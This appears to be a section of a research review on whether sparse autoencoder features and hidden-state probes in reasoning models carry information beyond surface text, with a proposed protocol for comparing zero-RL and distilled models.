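The form of the text can also reveal which answers are good. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from GRPO training and trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them. They measured how well the features separated the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are fully apart. The score was 0.005 for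 all 16,384 features and 0.79 for a selected few, but the researchers selected and scored those few on the same solutions. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no features that met the selection threshold.

They then tried to predict the reward from the text alone.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits and answer formatting | 0.83 |
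| Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly track whether a solution is complete, but the table supports a weaker claim. The 0.70 varied by ±0.20 across the data splits, and the wording still predicted the reward after the researchers removed the answer formatting. Some of that wording may reflect the topic or difficulty of the problem, but a classifier with no access to the activations could still tell high-reward from low-reward solutions fairly well.

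### Whether "reasoning features" detect reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect sparse autoencoders to pick up such cues. Suppose reasoning text produces activations

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of feature strength. In an idealised version, the expected squared strength that survives from the varying part is at most

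$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $a=b=1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda=0.4$, $u$ is 2 and the bound is about 5%. The cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared strength. The penalty falls hardest on whatever is spread thinly, even if that is where the reasoning happens.

The researchers then tested real features, taking the 100 that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably stronger. For 248 of the others, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning text meant to avoid activating it. None of the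 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

That standard is strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and features for simpler concepts might fail such a search too. Running the same search on features that researchers already trust would show how much a failure means. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread its reasoning over many. In a comparison of recipes, a feature for the word "wait" would look like a difference in reasoning, because distilled models built on Qwen2.5 write the word constantly and zero RL models from the same base hardly ever do.

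### A baseline that reads only the text

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with stronger controls. Their probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of checking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The team had decided in advance that a probe must beat the text classifier's AUROC by at least 0.05 to count as using information from the activations, and this one did not. Combining the probe's score with the text features still improved the prediction. A simpler text classifier did worse on the same eleven features and would have made the probe look better.

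The team kept all answers to a problem together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe can identify a problem it was trained on and rely on how often the model solved it.

Two probes on the same activations can give opposite results. Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from many points in each wrong answer. In some answers, continuations could still reach a correct result throughout, while in others they no longer could after one particular step. When the 8B model's answers were paired, one of each kind, a probe trained on final correctness scored the second kind higher in 76% of pairs. A probe trained mainly on the continuations' success rates did so in 40%. The probes also differed in other design choices, so the training labels may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Comparing probe results between two models requires using the same probe design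 for both.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe detects correct answers better in zero RL models than in distilled ones. Qwen2.5-32B is a good base for this comparison because both kinds of model have been built on it, so differences in pretraining can't explain the result. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B and DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B are zero RL models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is distilled, and so is Muennighoff and colleagues' model, though theirs started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B. That version and the base model serve as controls.

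All the models should answer the same questions, preferably newly generated ones that none of them can have memorised. Each model should run with the template and sampling settings from its own documentation. For Qwen3, for example, Alibaba uses a temperature of 0.6 in long-reasoning mode and a template with an empty reasoning block in direct mode. A second run with one plain prompt for all the models is a useful check. If the ranking of the models changes, the signal depends on how familiar the prompt is.

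Next, the researcher compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which stops the probe from scoring well by recognising hard questions. If question $q$ has $n_q^+$ correct and $n_q^-$ wrong answers, and $s$ is the probe's score, the measure for one model is

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{n_q^+n_q^-}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j],$$

with ties counting as half. This is the AUROC within each question, averaged over the set $Q$ of questions for which every model gave both kinds of answer. The questions must be hard enough. If two models each solve a question 95% of the time, the chance that both produce at least one wrong answer in 16 attempts is only 31%.

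The paired answers should also have similar lengths, a closed reasoning block and a final answer in the required place. Otherwise, the probe may only detect unfinished solutions. But when recipes produce very different lengths, matching on length may pair a typical answer from a distilled model with an unusually long one from a zero RL model. The researcher should therefore match once on token count and once on length relative to that model's other answers.

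A text-only classifier then goes through the same test. For example, the probe might score 0.84 on the distilled model and 0.80 on the zero RL model, while the text classifier scores 0.81 and 0.72. The distilled model has the higher probe score, but its activations add only 0.03 over the text, compared with 0.08 for the zero RL model. This comparison matters for any claim that a model "knows" something it has not written.

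Cut-offs and averages need a scale for each model. If $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal in model $m$, measured on separate questions, the scaled signal is

$$z=\frac{s-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}.$$

A deep-thinking ratio of 0.16 is two standard deviations below average in a model with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, but one above average in a model with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Scaling each model's scores by its own mean and standard deviation keeps a wordier style from being mistaken for shallower thinking. It also removes any real difference in the overall level, so the results should include the raw averages too. Scaling doesn't change $A$, which depends only on the order of the scores. The separate questions should also be used to determine whether higher or lower values of the signal mean "correct", since reinforcement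 learning can reverse the direction. For sparse autoencoder features, a fixed dictionary shared by all the models similarly helps make them comparable.

Finally, the researcher repeats the test on a second lineage, using the same probe design, layer-selection method and required margin. Olmo 3 suits this well because its base model, unlike Qwen2.5-32B, already writes "wait" often. A result that holds in both is therefore less likely to depend on how often the base model writes the word. The Allen Institute also publishes Olmo 3 Think after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, so the researcher can see at which stage a signal changes.

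Even then, comparing public models can't fully separate the possible causes. Each Olmo stage changes the data along with the objective, and the Qwen2.5-32B models differ in their teachers, amount of training and learning rates. Testing on more questions makes each model's result more precise, but the comparison of recipes still uses only two or three models of each kind. To separate the causes, someone would have to train new models from the same base model on the same questions: one with reinforcement learning, one with SFT on that model's correct answers, and one with SFT on a stronger teacher's answers, each with several random seeds.
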